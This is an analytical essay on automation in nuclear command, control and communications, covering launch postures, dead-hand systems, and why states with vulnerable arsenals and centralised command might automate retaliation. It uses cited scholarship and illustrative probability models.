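# Why states with vulnerable nuclear forces and centralised command may automate them

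## What does it mean to automate nuclear forces and launch postures?

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs a way for its leaders to learn of an attack, decide on a response and get orders to the crews who would carry it out, perhaps while warheads are still landing. The sensors, command posts, people and communication links that do this make up its nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3. Computers have done part of this work since the 1960s, and governments now have to decide how much more to automate. Several scholars expect the states most willing to automate to be those that fear losing their weapons or leaders to a first strike and let very few people order a launch. To judge that prediction, we need to define some terms and describe fairly precisely what could be automated.

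### Striking back, and who may order it

A second strike is nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack. It is secure if the attacker cannot prevent it and vulnerable if the attacker might be able to. Deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union relied heavily on both sides having secure second strikes, because neither could then expect to gain by striking first.

An attacker has two ways of preventing a retaliatory strike. A counterforce strike targets the opponent's nuclear weapons, such as missiles in silos, bombers on runways, mobile launchers and submarines. Decapitation kills or cuts off the leaders who can order nuclear use. It can work even where counterforce fails, because an intact missile is useless if nobody with the authority to release it can reach its crew. To guard against decapitation, American planners put command posts inside mountains. The former Pentagon adviser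 Hays (2026) recounts in *On the Precipice* that the Air Force also kept a command post in the air at all times.

A state's vulnerability to decapitation depends partly on how many people can order a nuclear strike. Under centralised command, only the top leader or a very small group can authorise nuclear use. The usual remedy is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise human subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Real systems mix the two. In normal times only the American president can authorise nuclear use, but Hays describes classified procedures under which a general or admiral aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations once the command centres on the ground stop working.

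Pre-delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also increases the number of people who could fire by mistake or on their own initiative. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because leaders want weapons that are always usable when properly ordered and never usable otherwise. Military writers call the "always" requirement positive control and the "never" requirement negative control. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), thinks it is effectively impossible to satisfy both. For example, coded locks on warheads, which the United States fitted more widely after the Cuban Missile Crisis, stop a rogue crew from firing but also stop a loyal crew whose superiors died before they could send the code.

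### One retaliation, from sensor to impact

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, stress that nuclear states differ widely in the scale, doctrine and civilian oversight of their systems. The American system is not typical, but it makes the best example because it has the fullest public record. Suppose an intercontinental missile has just left a silo in Russia and will land in about half an hour.

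Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's motor. The United States launched the first of its Defense Support Program warning satellites in 1970, adding to radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that already covered the polar routes. Signal processors, not people, search the data for signs of a launch or a ballistic path, and the system raises an alert when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Because people have little left to do at this stage, further automation would mostly improve what is already automated, such as with software that recognises a launch sooner or combines data from different sensors more quickly.

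Someone then has to judge whether the alert is true. American practice calls for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar. This rule guards against false positives, which are warnings of attacks that are not happening, but it slightly raises the chance of a false negative, which is a failure to warn of a real attack. The recorded scares were false positives. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack and pushed American nuclear forces to a higher alert.

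Software already classifies and describes apparent threats, and officers decide whether they are real. More automation here might mean a program that estimates the probability of an attack or, at a further stage, fewer watch officers between the sensors and the leader. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes a difficulty specific to this task, which is that engineers would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks because no large collection of real ones exists.

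When the warning reaches the president, only minutes remain to decide how to respond. Software in the command centres shows the options and their likely consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence (AI) to also draft strike options and re-rank them as the attack unfolds, while humans still make the final choice. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all declared that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

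If the president orders a strike, the order must reach the crews through whatever communications survive the attack, and the crews must be able to tell that it is genuine. Automation at this stage helps deliver the order but does not decide whether to give it. After a person decides to strike, software composes an encrypted emergency action message. Ground radios, satellites and aircraft carry it, and some of the aircraft trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines. Some of this automation is decades old. Once a person activated the Strategic Air Command's 1968 control system, it could deliver the order even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Moscow also had an automated network for broadcasting battle orders. Newer ideas include networks that reroute themselves around damage and long-endurance drones that replace lost satellites. Horowitz and colleagues consider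 these ideas promising but speculative.

A crew at the silo or aboard the submarine carries out a launch order, but machines now do much of the preparation. After the Cold War, Moscow and Washington stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and the American ones reportedly pointed at open ocean instead. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that either side could restore its wartime targets in ten seconds, and that a Russian missile fired without a flight plan, for instance by accident, would automatically revert to its target in the United States. Automating the launch itself would mean that the order fires the weapon directly, with no crew able to refuse.

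After launch, a ballistic missile steers itself by inertial instruments, sometimes with a fix on the stars, and nobody can call it back. Few people object to this complete automation, because a person has already chosen the target and the time of launch. They object to vehicles that go out before anyone has made those choices, such as an uncrewed bomber or submarine patrolling with nuclear warheads. Its commanders would depend on a radio link that could fail and software that an enemy might hack, and they would have to assume that nobody was needed at the controls. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber partly because of its nuclear mission.

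Machines already carry out most of the first and last steps in the sequence. They do much less in the middle, where people judge the warning, decide whether to launch, and release the weapon. The argument about states with vulnerable nuclear forces and centralised command mainly concerns these middle steps.

### When to fire

A launch posture is a state's standing plan for how ready its weapons are and when it would fire them. The same equipment can support very different postures. Three are relevant here, ordered from the latest launch decision to the earliest.

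Riding out an attack means waiting until it has landed before deciding to retaliate. A false alarm then does little harm, because no explosions follow. But the posture works only if enough weapons, leaders and communication links between them survive the attack.

A state that doubts its forces would survive a first strike can choose launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Its silos then do not need to withstand a hit, because their missiles will have left before the enemy's warheads arrive. But the decision to fire depends entirely on detection and assessment completed within a missile's flight time, and a false positive can start the war that the posture is meant to deter.

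In pre-emption, a state strikes first because it believes the other side is about to. No missile is in the air yet, so satellites and radars have no launch to detect, and leaders must infer the other side's intention from evidence such as troop movements and communications. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that any software could do this reliably. There are no data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, and the opposing leaders may not have decided whether to attack. A state preparing to strike first can also look much like one preparing to retaliate against a strike it fears.

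Each posture gives a government different reasons to automate. A government that plans to ride out an attack needs communications that will survive it, or a way to retaliate without its leaders. One that plans to launch on warning needs fast, trustworthy sensors, and one that is considering pre-emption wants help interpreting intelligence. Pre-delegation determines who may fire, not when, so a government can combine it with more than one of these postures. Horowitz nonetheless lists it with launch on warning among the less stable arrangements states may adopt if they fear AI is making conventional war too fast for them.

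### Kinds and degrees of automation

Most automation in nuclear forces so far applies if-then rules written by engineers. Airline autopilots work the same way, and they perform very well in the conditions their designers foresaw. Outside those conditions, rule-based systems often do badly because they can only apply their rules.

Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with patterns that a training procedure extracts from data. It can find regularities that engineers had not thought of, but it can also fail in ways they did not expect. An adversary can cause failures by tampering with the training data or by crafting inputs that the system misreads with high confidence. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought these weaknesses disqualified machine learning from running high-risk nuclear tasks without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to avoid using it that way.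 They generally use "automated" to mean rule-based.

Official interest has grown since then. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, and promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that integration has begun, but their evidence is indirect. It consists largely of statements of intent like Cotton's and agreements that let researchers at the nuclear weapons laboratories test commercial models, neither of which shows that a model has been put inside the command system.

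The distinction between rule-based and machine-learning systems is less important to the hypothesis about insecure states than it may seem, because such a state could automate retaliation without waiting for better AI. A crude system needs sensors, a timer and a few if-then rules, all of which engineers had decades ago.

The role that people keep matters more. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot take a given step unless a person acts to authorise it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts and a supervisor can intervene. Under full autonomy, it acts for a time without supervision. These descriptions apply to single steps, so a state can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop for launch while software alone raises the alarm that prompts the launch. Recommending a strike also differs from executing one, because a person must still order it. Automation bias, the tendency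 to follow a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking, can reduce this difference.

A dead hand is a system meant to ensure retaliation when leaders no longer respond. It can be fully automatic or leave the last decision to a human. The word "automated" covers both dead hands and more ordinary machinery.

| System | What happens automatically | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet early-warning display, 1983 | A satellite signal sets off a siren and a screen that flashes "launch" and "missile strike" | Judge whether the alarm is true and report to superiors |
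| Strategic Air Command's order relay, 1968 | The order travels on to the forces after activation | Decide, activate the relay and launch the weapons |
| Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo | The weapon navigates to a coast or a fleet | Decide to launch it, on the public evidence |
| Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, on most accounts | Sensors look for nuclear explosions; if the General Staff is silent, launch authority passes to officers in a bunker | Activate the system in a crisis; take the last decision in the bunker |
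| A fully automatic dead hand | Everything from detection to launch | Switch it on beforehand |

A report that a country "has automated its nuclear forces" could refer to any of these rows, and their risks have little in common. A bad display can mislead an officer who can still disbelieve it, as the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov did during the 1983 false alarm. A fully automatic dead hand could act on false data without any officer to question it.

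### The hypothesis

The prediction about which states will automate has three parts, and they do not all come from the same authors.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state worried about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may be more willing than others to adopt "risky forms of autonomy". Extra speed or endurance adds little for a state that is sure it can retaliate, but a less secure state may think the benefits worth the risk of an accident. They say such a state might automate early warning to respond faster, put nuclear weapons on autonomous platforms that can stay out longer, automate more of target selection, or move to a more automated launch posture. They do not expect all four to happen together.

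*Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), by the security scholar Johnson, gives more weight to domestic politics. Johnson argues that an authoritarian regime that fears a coup or foreign interference may hand nuclear tasks to machines, because fewer people outside the ruler's trusted circle would then need to take part. His examples are China, North Korea and Pakistan. Horowitz and colleagues had raised the same possibility in passing, and Horowitz develops it in 2026. He argues that having fewer people between an autocrat and a launch centralises authority, so such regimes "might be more risk-acceptant" about dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear systems.

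Democracies can have centralised command as well as autocracies. The American president has sole authority over nuclear use, and Saltini and colleagues describe India's arrangements, like Pakistan's, as relatively centralised. The argument depends on a ruler's distrust of the officers who would have to pass on and carry out the order. That motive is weaker or absent in a democracy with centralised command, so this part of the hypothesis gives little reason to expect such a state to automate.

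Johnson describes an undemocratic state with relatively centralised command, which doubts that its arsenal would survive an attack and depends on the public accepting official narratives for its legitimacy. He writes that such a state would see more merit in automation and worry less about its risks, "least of all the ethical, human cognitive, or moral challenges". He expects democracies to be "more reticent and encumbered", because their leaders answer to voters, their civil-military relations are mature and they share values with allies.

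The claim of indifference to ethical and cognitive risk goes well beyond the others. Insecurity and distrust of officers affect what a government stands to gain from machines, whereas indifference concerns what its rulers care about. The systems they build are poor evidence of that, because a government that agonised over the risks could build the same dead hand as one that gave them no thought.

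All of this is a conditional prediction about tendencies, worded with "may" and "might", and Horowitz adds "all else being equal". It allows for insecure autocracies that keep launch decisions in human hands. Horowitz also concedes that AI's integration into nuclear forces is too recent to judge its effects empirically, and leaves the link between insecurity and automation as an open question for the coming years.

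The hypothesis is that fear of a first strike and distrust of its own officers make a government readier to automate the riskier tasks of judging warnings, deciding whether to launch or releasing weapons. Counting a state's automated systems would not test this. The United States has elected leaders and confidence in its second-strike capability, yet it would look like the leading case on such a count because it was among the first to automate warning and the relay of orders.

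## Why would fear of losing the second strike make automation attractive?

A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if someone with the authority to order retaliation survives, the order reaches the crews, and the crews have enough weapons left to fire. The overall chance of retaliation is the product of the chances of success at each step, so it can be much lower than any of them.

Suppose a state's leaders have a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack. If they survive, their order has a 60% chance of getting through, and if it does, there is a 70% chance that enough weapons remain. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The chance of retaliation is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so an attacker would escape it about four times in five. A secure state with a nearly 97% chance at each step would retaliate about 90% of the time.

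If both states had a machine that retaliates even when the leaders are dead, the vulnerable state's chance of retaliating would double, from 0.21 to 0.42, while the secure state's would rise only from 0.90 to 0.93. If the machine is equally likely to cause an accident in either country, the vulnerable state gets about seven times the increase for the same risk. This is the core of the claim by Horowitz and colleagues that insecure states will tolerate riskier automation.

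### Launching before the missiles land

Leaders who doubt they could retaliate later are also more tempted to launch on warning. A simple model shows how sure they would need to be that the warning was true.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, and s the chance of retaliating after riding it out. Let F be the cost of launching on a false alarm, and L the cost of losing the ability to retaliate against a real attack. Leaders who launch at once pay F if the alarm is false, so their expected cost is (1 − p)F. Leaders who wait pay L only if the attack is real and retaliation then fails, so their expected cost is pL(1 − s). Launching looks better when waiting costs more, which happens when

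p > F / (F + L(1 − s))

| | Vulnerable state (s = 0.21) | Secure state (s = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting if the attack is real | 0.79L | 0.10L |
| Launch threshold if F = L | 56% | 91% |
| Launch threshold if F = 5L | 86% | 98% |

If F and L are equal, the vulnerable state launches when it is only slightly more than 50% sure that the attack is real. Treating them as equal probably favours launching too much, because a launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war against an enemy whose forces are intact. When F is five times L, both thresholds rise and the gap between them narrows, but the vulnerable state would still launch with up to a 14% chance that the alarm is false, compared with 2% for the secure state.

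As the top row of the table shows, a vulnerable state has more to fear from a false negative. If its sensors miss a real attack, it has to ride out the attack whether it planned to or not, and in this example it loses about eight times as much as the secure state does. Horowitz and colleagues likewise argue, without the formula, that a state confident of its second strike loses less from a missed warning and so has less reason to rely heavily on automated systems. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms. A government with that priority will want more sensitive sensors, which usually produce more false alarms.

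The model assumes that a launch on warning always succeeds, although the order would still have to reach the crews within minutes. It leaves out intermediate steps, such as getting bombers into the air or moving the leader to a shelter. It also treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, but an enemy that knows the other side has a low threshold may be deterred or may be frightened into striking first. It takes p as given, although the probability that an alarm is true depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the sensors.

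L is the hardest term to interpret. Retaliation does not undo an attack, so leaders who cared only about saving lives might set L close to zero. The threshold would then be close to 100% for every state, however vulnerable. But governments have a reason to set L high in advance, because an enemy may not believe a threat that a government would not want to carry out. The pressure to launch early therefore depends on how much leaders value retaliation as well as on how vulnerable their forces are.

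A president could apply the formula's threshold without a machine. Automation becomes attractive when people are too slow to make the decision or may not live to make it. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI. Half a minute is too short for a leader to consult anyone, but that is also a reason not to decide in that time, and Pakistan did not respond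 with nuclear weapons.

### What automation offers at each weak point

Software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think before the missile arrives. Horowitz thinks this could improve stability, because people with more time rely less on snap judgement. But the extra time helps stability only if leaders use it to check the warning, and a government that fears acting too late could instead use it to make sure that its missiles leave in time.

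Large numbers of cheap satellites may be the most useful technology for getting orders through. States have relied on a few big communication and warning satellites in high orbits, and an attacker could plan to disable each of them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect large constellations in low orbit to replace them and make nuclear command harder to destroy. They note that SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in orbit by April 2024. Such improvements carry much less risk than the other uses of automation because people still decide whether to give the order.

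A state could protect its weapons by putting them on uncrewed platforms that can stay away from their bases for longer. Horowitz and colleagues note that B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of at most 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. An uncrewed bomber refuelled in the air might fly for several days, limited mainly by engine lubricants and reliability. Horowitz thinks such platforms could make retaliation more reliable for a country with few nuclear weapons, since an attacker would catch fewer of those weapons on the ground. Lower cost also makes uncrewed platforms attractive to poorer states, although cheap drones would be easier to shoot down.

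These platforms create dangers that a missile in a silo does not. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed on its territory in 2011, and a similar crash of a nuclear-armed aircraft would give a foreign state a warhead. The gain in security may also be small. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo, could probably get past American missile defences, but it can strike only targets at sea or near the coast. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that it would improve Russia's overall deterrent only marginally.

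Leaders who may not survive a first strike can automate retaliation with a "dead hand", a system that can launch even if they are killed. In the three-step calculation, this can bring the largest gain because it bypasses the weakest step, the leaders' survival. The system still needs working communications and surviving weapons, and if officers in a bunker make the final decision, they must be alive and willing to launch. Some analysts argue that a dead hand would relieve the pressure to launch early, since leaders who expect retaliation to happen without them can wait.

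### Why arsenals and leaders look easier to destroy

Cold War planners mostly imagined one side's nuclear missiles destroying the other's. Conventional missiles are now accurate enough to threaten some of the same targets. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson argues that AI could help a military find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might then be more willing to try, and the defender could lose part of its arsenal in what the attacker regarded as a conventional war.

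Leaders have also become visibly easier to kill or capture. Israel killed several of Iran's most senior commanders in the opening hours of its air campaign in June 2025, and American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in January 2026. Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. A ruler who has them might conclude that his bunker is less safe than he thought, or that his arsenal has deterred such an operation against him. Either conclusion would make him value assured retaliation more, but only the first would make him doubt that he could order it.

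Missile defence adds a fourth step, because the surviving missiles must also reach their targets. If they had an 80% chance of reaching them, the vulnerable state's overall chance would fall from 21% to 17%. Current defences could not stop a large attack, but they might cope with the few missiles left after a first strike, so planners worry more about first strikes and missile defence in combination. American policy has encouraged this worry by grouping them together. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in The New Republic, criticised an American policy report for treating attacks on missiles before launch as part of missile defence. She thought other nuclear powers would see this as a first-strike capability.

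Cyberattacks could disrupt every step of retaliation by blinding sensors, blocking orders or disabling launchers. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the United States planned to disrupt Soviet command with electronic warfare. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and according to one account it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Lindsay also stresses that it is hard to gain remote access to a nuclear command system and control it secretly. Some systems give hackers very little to attack. British submarine captains, for instance, carry letters with instructions for what to do after a nuclear strike on Britain.

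Fear of cyberattack can persist without evidence of one. An attacker has to keep an intrusion secret, because the victim would otherwise repair the weakness, so finding nothing does not prove that a network is clean. But this fear is a poor reason to automate because, as Lindsay notes, more sophisticated command systems fail in more complicated ways and give hackers more to attack. A government that mainly feared hackers would do better with simple equipment, paper orders and trusted people.

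### Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

Silos do not move, so an attacker can know their positions years in advance. Mobile launchers and submarines survive mainly because an attacker cannot find them. If AI made them easy to find, many states that now feel fairly secure would have reason to worry.

Satellites can now photograph targets more often and in finer detail. According to Fetter and Sankaran, two French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s and early 1990s could photograph a given place once a day, showing details about 10 metres across. The company Planet now operates 21 small SkySat satellites that pass over a target six times a day on average and show details of half a metre, and it plans up to 30 passes a day. People could never examine all of these images, but image-recognition software can. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute,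 reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making disarming strikes more feasible. Horowitz and colleagues object that part of their case rests on satellites passing over the roads used by mobile launchers every 24 minutes, with drones helping to fill the gaps. A launcher at 40 kilometres an hour could move 16 kilometres between passes. It could also keep moving while the attacker sent its position to a weapon and while the weapon was in flight. Its crew could hide in tunnels, put out decoys or jam the drones. Horowitz and colleagues think the calculations that favour the attacker assume a surprise attack in peacetime, when the attacker's sensors all work and the defender is not trying to hide.

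Finding one launcher is also much easier than destroying all of them at once. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives, and one missile can destroy a city. The attacker would also have to deal with the enemy's submarines and silos in the same few minutes. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that the attacker would have to prevent the enemy from launching on warning.

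Submarines are even harder to target. A hunter has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, fix its position, and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Horowitz and colleagues dispute some analysts' expectation that swarms of cheap underwater drones will make this routine. Small drones carry short-range sensors, so covering even a modest area of ocean would take a great many of them. Their batteries run down, and the gliders that can stay out for very long periods are too slow to follow a submarine. Radio works badly under water, so the drones would have to send their findings through relays on the surface or in the air, which the defender could jam. An attacker would have to overcome these problems for every submarine at nearly the same time.

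Geography makes some submarine fleets easier to find than others. Horowitz and colleagues say that only British and Chinese submarines must pass through narrow waters to reach their main targets, and that China can cover the same targets with mobile missiles on land. But *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that relying on those missiles is a weakness for China. China's Type 094 submarines are far noisier than American or Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which even their newest missile cannot reach most of the United States. China would then depend heavily on its mobile missiles, so even a modest improvement in tracking them would matter more to China than to a state with a quiet submarine fleet.

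The sceptics have the better technical argument for now. Horowitz concedes that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI software has advanced very quickly, but several of the main obstacles would remain even with better software: batteries, underwater communication and the time a weapon takes to arrive. The sceptics' argument is weaker for a small country with few launchers and few roads, and Lieber and Press made their case partly about North Korea.

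Finding an opponent's weapons also does not always tempt a state to attack them. *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) notes that for much of the Cold War, the United States could supposedly track Soviet submarines as they left port, but never used this opportunity to strike.

### Acting on perceived vulnerability

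Much of the technical debate concerns whether an attacker could be confident enough to strike, which is a separate question from what the defender fears. In the example of the 20 launchers, the 64% chance that at least one missile survives would make an attack reckless, but it still leaves the defender with a 36% chance of losing every launcher. Horowitz's objections are good reasons to expect attackers to hold back, but they may do little to reassure a government that has to plan for an enemy who attacks anyway.

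Leaders also act on their own estimate of s, since nobody can measure the true value without a war. Suppose that a state's real chance of retaliating is 60%, but its leaders think it is 21%. With F equal to L, they should launch only if they are at least 71% sure that an attack is real, but they will launch at 56%. They would therefore fire on an alarm they judged 65% likely to be true, although by their own values they should have waited. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that military automation threatens its deterrent may raise its alert level or delegate launch authority.

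States cannot easily reassure their rivals, because none can prove that it has no secret way to track their nuclear forces. Johnson argues that Chinese and Russian strategists tend to read hostile intent into American capabilities and assume that future ones will threaten them, so even modest progress could add to their fears. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University who describe growing Chinese and Russian concern about technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raised a similar worry about American forces, warning that AI and better sensors could expose the country's missile submarines. It proposed mobile land-based missiles as insurance, although these are the kind of weapon that Chinese analysts fear could be tracked.

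### Other remedies for a vulnerable arsenal

Automation is only one way a state can respond to the fear of losing its second strike. Johnson lists others, including building more weapons, keeping them at higher alert and abandoning a no-first-use pledge. A state can also dig more silos or make more of its missiles mobile. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan has responded to India's missile defences partly by developing missiles that carry several warheads. They also find that states are improving the early-warning systems needed for launch on warning, but that AI has not yet been directly linked to these efforts.

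Another reason to expect restraint, according to Horowitz, is that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and they increasingly understand how algorithms fail. He accepts that a military in real fear of decapitation might in theory consider fully automating its early warning, but he thinks this is less likely in practice. This makes such extreme cases less probable, but an insecure state still has more to gain from taking the risk than a secure one does.

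Automation should appeal most to a state that cannot afford the alternatives or cannot wait for them. A fleet of quiet submarines takes decades and a lot of money, whereas a crude dead hand might take a few years. Horowitz suggests that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. That would complicate arms control, because a treaty that kept an insecure state's arsenal small might leave it more tempted to automate what it had.

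## Why might centralised command favour machines over trusted officers?

Automatic retaliation helps most where a first strike could kill everyone with the authority to order a nuclear response. But a ruler who fears such a strike could more simply pre-delegate launch authority to officers, as American presidents did for part of the Cold War, which requires no sensors or software. The hypothesis must therefore explain why some rulers would rather rely on a machine than on their own officers.

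### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver set out the standard framework in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Under assertive control, the political leadership keeps the authority to use nuclear weapons, and as much of the physical ability as it can. Under delegative control, subordinate commanders hold both. Most systems fall between the two. Feaver had very little data on the newer nuclear states, so he worked from general principles to predict which kind of control each would tend towards.

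According to Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, assertive and delegative states store and equip their weapons differently. An assertive state keeps warheads apart from missiles, fits locks that open only with codes from the centre, and writes detailed procedures for a crisis. A delegative state gives its crews complete weapons with few locks and leaves commanders room to improvise.

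Feaver predicted that control would be more assertive where relations between political leaders and the armed forces are volatile, as in countries with a history of coups or with leaders who politicise the army to keep it in line. He predicted more delegative control where leaders need weapons ready for immediate use, because they think war is likely or doubt that their arsenal and command posts would survive an attack. Assembling weapons and sending out codes takes time, which a state under attack may not have.

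The predictions conflict for an insecure autocracy that fears both a coup and a first strike. Fear of a coup is a reason to lock the weapons and keep the warheads in a depot, while fear of a first strike is a reason to give crews complete weapons. Giving one person all the authority also makes that person an obvious target. A machine appears to resolve the conflict because it could respond as quickly as an officer with a weapon at hand and would never join a plot.

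Arceneaux found that Feaver's predictions fit India and Pakistan poorly. India has had no coup attempt since independence in 1947, even after a humiliating defeat by China in 1962, so Feaver's theory predicts loose control. But Indian civilians held the warheads while the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft, and arming a weapon took two codes entered together. Pakistan gave its officers much more freedom despite its repeated coups. Arceneaux concluded that vulnerability could not explain the difference either, because both countries border a stronger rival, China for India and India for Pakistan.

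The conclusion about vulnerability is doubtful. It rests largely on an index that averages a country's share of world population, steel production, energy use and military strength. India scores lower than China on this index, but Pakistani generals, unlike Indian generals, have to worry about a much larger army overrunning their country. Pakistan may simply have had a greater need for speed.

The result on coups is more convincing, and it shows a gap in Feaver's reasoning. A ruler who fears his officers can tighten control only while he is stronger than they are. In Pakistan the army was already the stronger side, and it had little reason to lock itself out of its own weapons. Automation likewise requires a ruler who fears his officers enough to want a machine and is still strong enough to impose one. Two countries are not much evidence, though, and scholars have added little since. Arceneaux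 (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still treated the frameworks Feaver and Sagan developed just after the Cold War as the most direct accounts available.

Apartheid South Africa fits Feaver's prediction about instability better. Its government built six nuclear bombs during the 1980s, as its hold on the country weakened. It stored the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults. To assemble one, the president had to send simultaneous orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains of command. These controls relied on vaults, keys and people who checked one another. But South Africa faced no major external threat and did not need to fire quickly, so it never had to reconcile tight control with speed.

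### Officers who fire and officers who refuse

An officer can betray a ruler by firing without an order or by refusing to fire when ordered. The remedies for these are different.

Pre-delegation increases the danger that an officer will fire without orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler pre-delegates authority to 50 officers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of misusing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, in a given year and about 39% over a decade. Even a loyal officer might misuse it. Arceneaux notes that a field commander might fire because he is about to lose a battle.

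Refusal becomes more likely as the chain of command gets longer. If an order must pass through ten people who are each 95% likely to obey, it has a 60% chance of getting through, compared with 86% for three people. Horowitz expects autocrats to worry about refusal, since soldiers who secretly oppose the regime might disobey an order to use nuclear weapons.

But people who can block an order out of disloyalty can also block a mistaken one. If each person had a 20% chance of stopping a launch based on a false alarm, a chain of ten would stop 89% of such launches and a chain of three only 49%. A fully automatic system would have nobody to stop them. This assumes that each person decides independently, whereas real officers influence one another, and panic or mutiny could spread through the chain. Even so, a ruler who removes people to make obedience more certain loses some protection against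 mistaken launches.

Coded locks guard against crews firing without orders, and they leave the launch decision to people. A ruler who worries only about rogue crews should therefore choose locks, which centralise control without automating anything. However, locks do not stop crews from refusing to launch, and they make a decapitation strike more dangerous.

Governments have also found it hard to help one another with locks. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarises a workshop of fifty specialists, some of whom said that American attempts to share lock technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had failed. Arceneaux reports that Pakistan hesitated to accept American components for fear that they would disable its arsenal. But a government that can build a warhead can probably build a simple lock, and Pakistan later made its own.

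### Alternatives to automation

A ruler who fears decapitation has at least five ways to respond. They differ in price, in how much they would help someone plotting a coup, and in their risks of accidental use (from faulty design or careless handling) and unauthorised use (people firing without orders).

| Response | Cost | Exposure to a coup | Accidental or unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More survivable forces and command posts | High, and may take decades | Low for bunkers, higher for submarines and remote bases | Low, because nobody has to hurry |
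| Line of succession | Very low | High if the heir commands troops | Low, unless two people claim authority |
| Launch on warning | High, for satellites, radars and ready missiles | Fairly low, because the ruler still gives the order | High risk of firing on a false alarm |
| Pre-delegation | Very low | High | High, and rises with the number of officers |
| Automatic retaliation | Moderate for a crude system, high for a well-tested one | Low from launch crews, higher from engineers and whoever controls the switch | Less unauthorised firing by crews, more risk from faults and false data |

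Survivable forces and command posts are the safest choice for a state that can afford them, because they remove the pressure to fire early or delegate launch authority. But in a 2019 essay, Vipin Narang, who studies nuclear strategy, pointed out that some states cannot build the hardened and redundant communications that the United States has. A poor state may be able to afford the cheaper parts, such as buried cables, backup radios and a second command post. India has prepared shelters for the people who hold launch authority.

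Some survivable forces are a problem for a ruler who distrusts his officers. A submarine is hard to destroy because it hides and seldom communicates, which also makes its crew hard to supervise. The government must either trust the crew with everything it needs to fire, as Britain does, or withhold a code that may never reach the submarine. An autocrat might prefer missiles in a mountain near the capital, even though an enemy could find them more easily.

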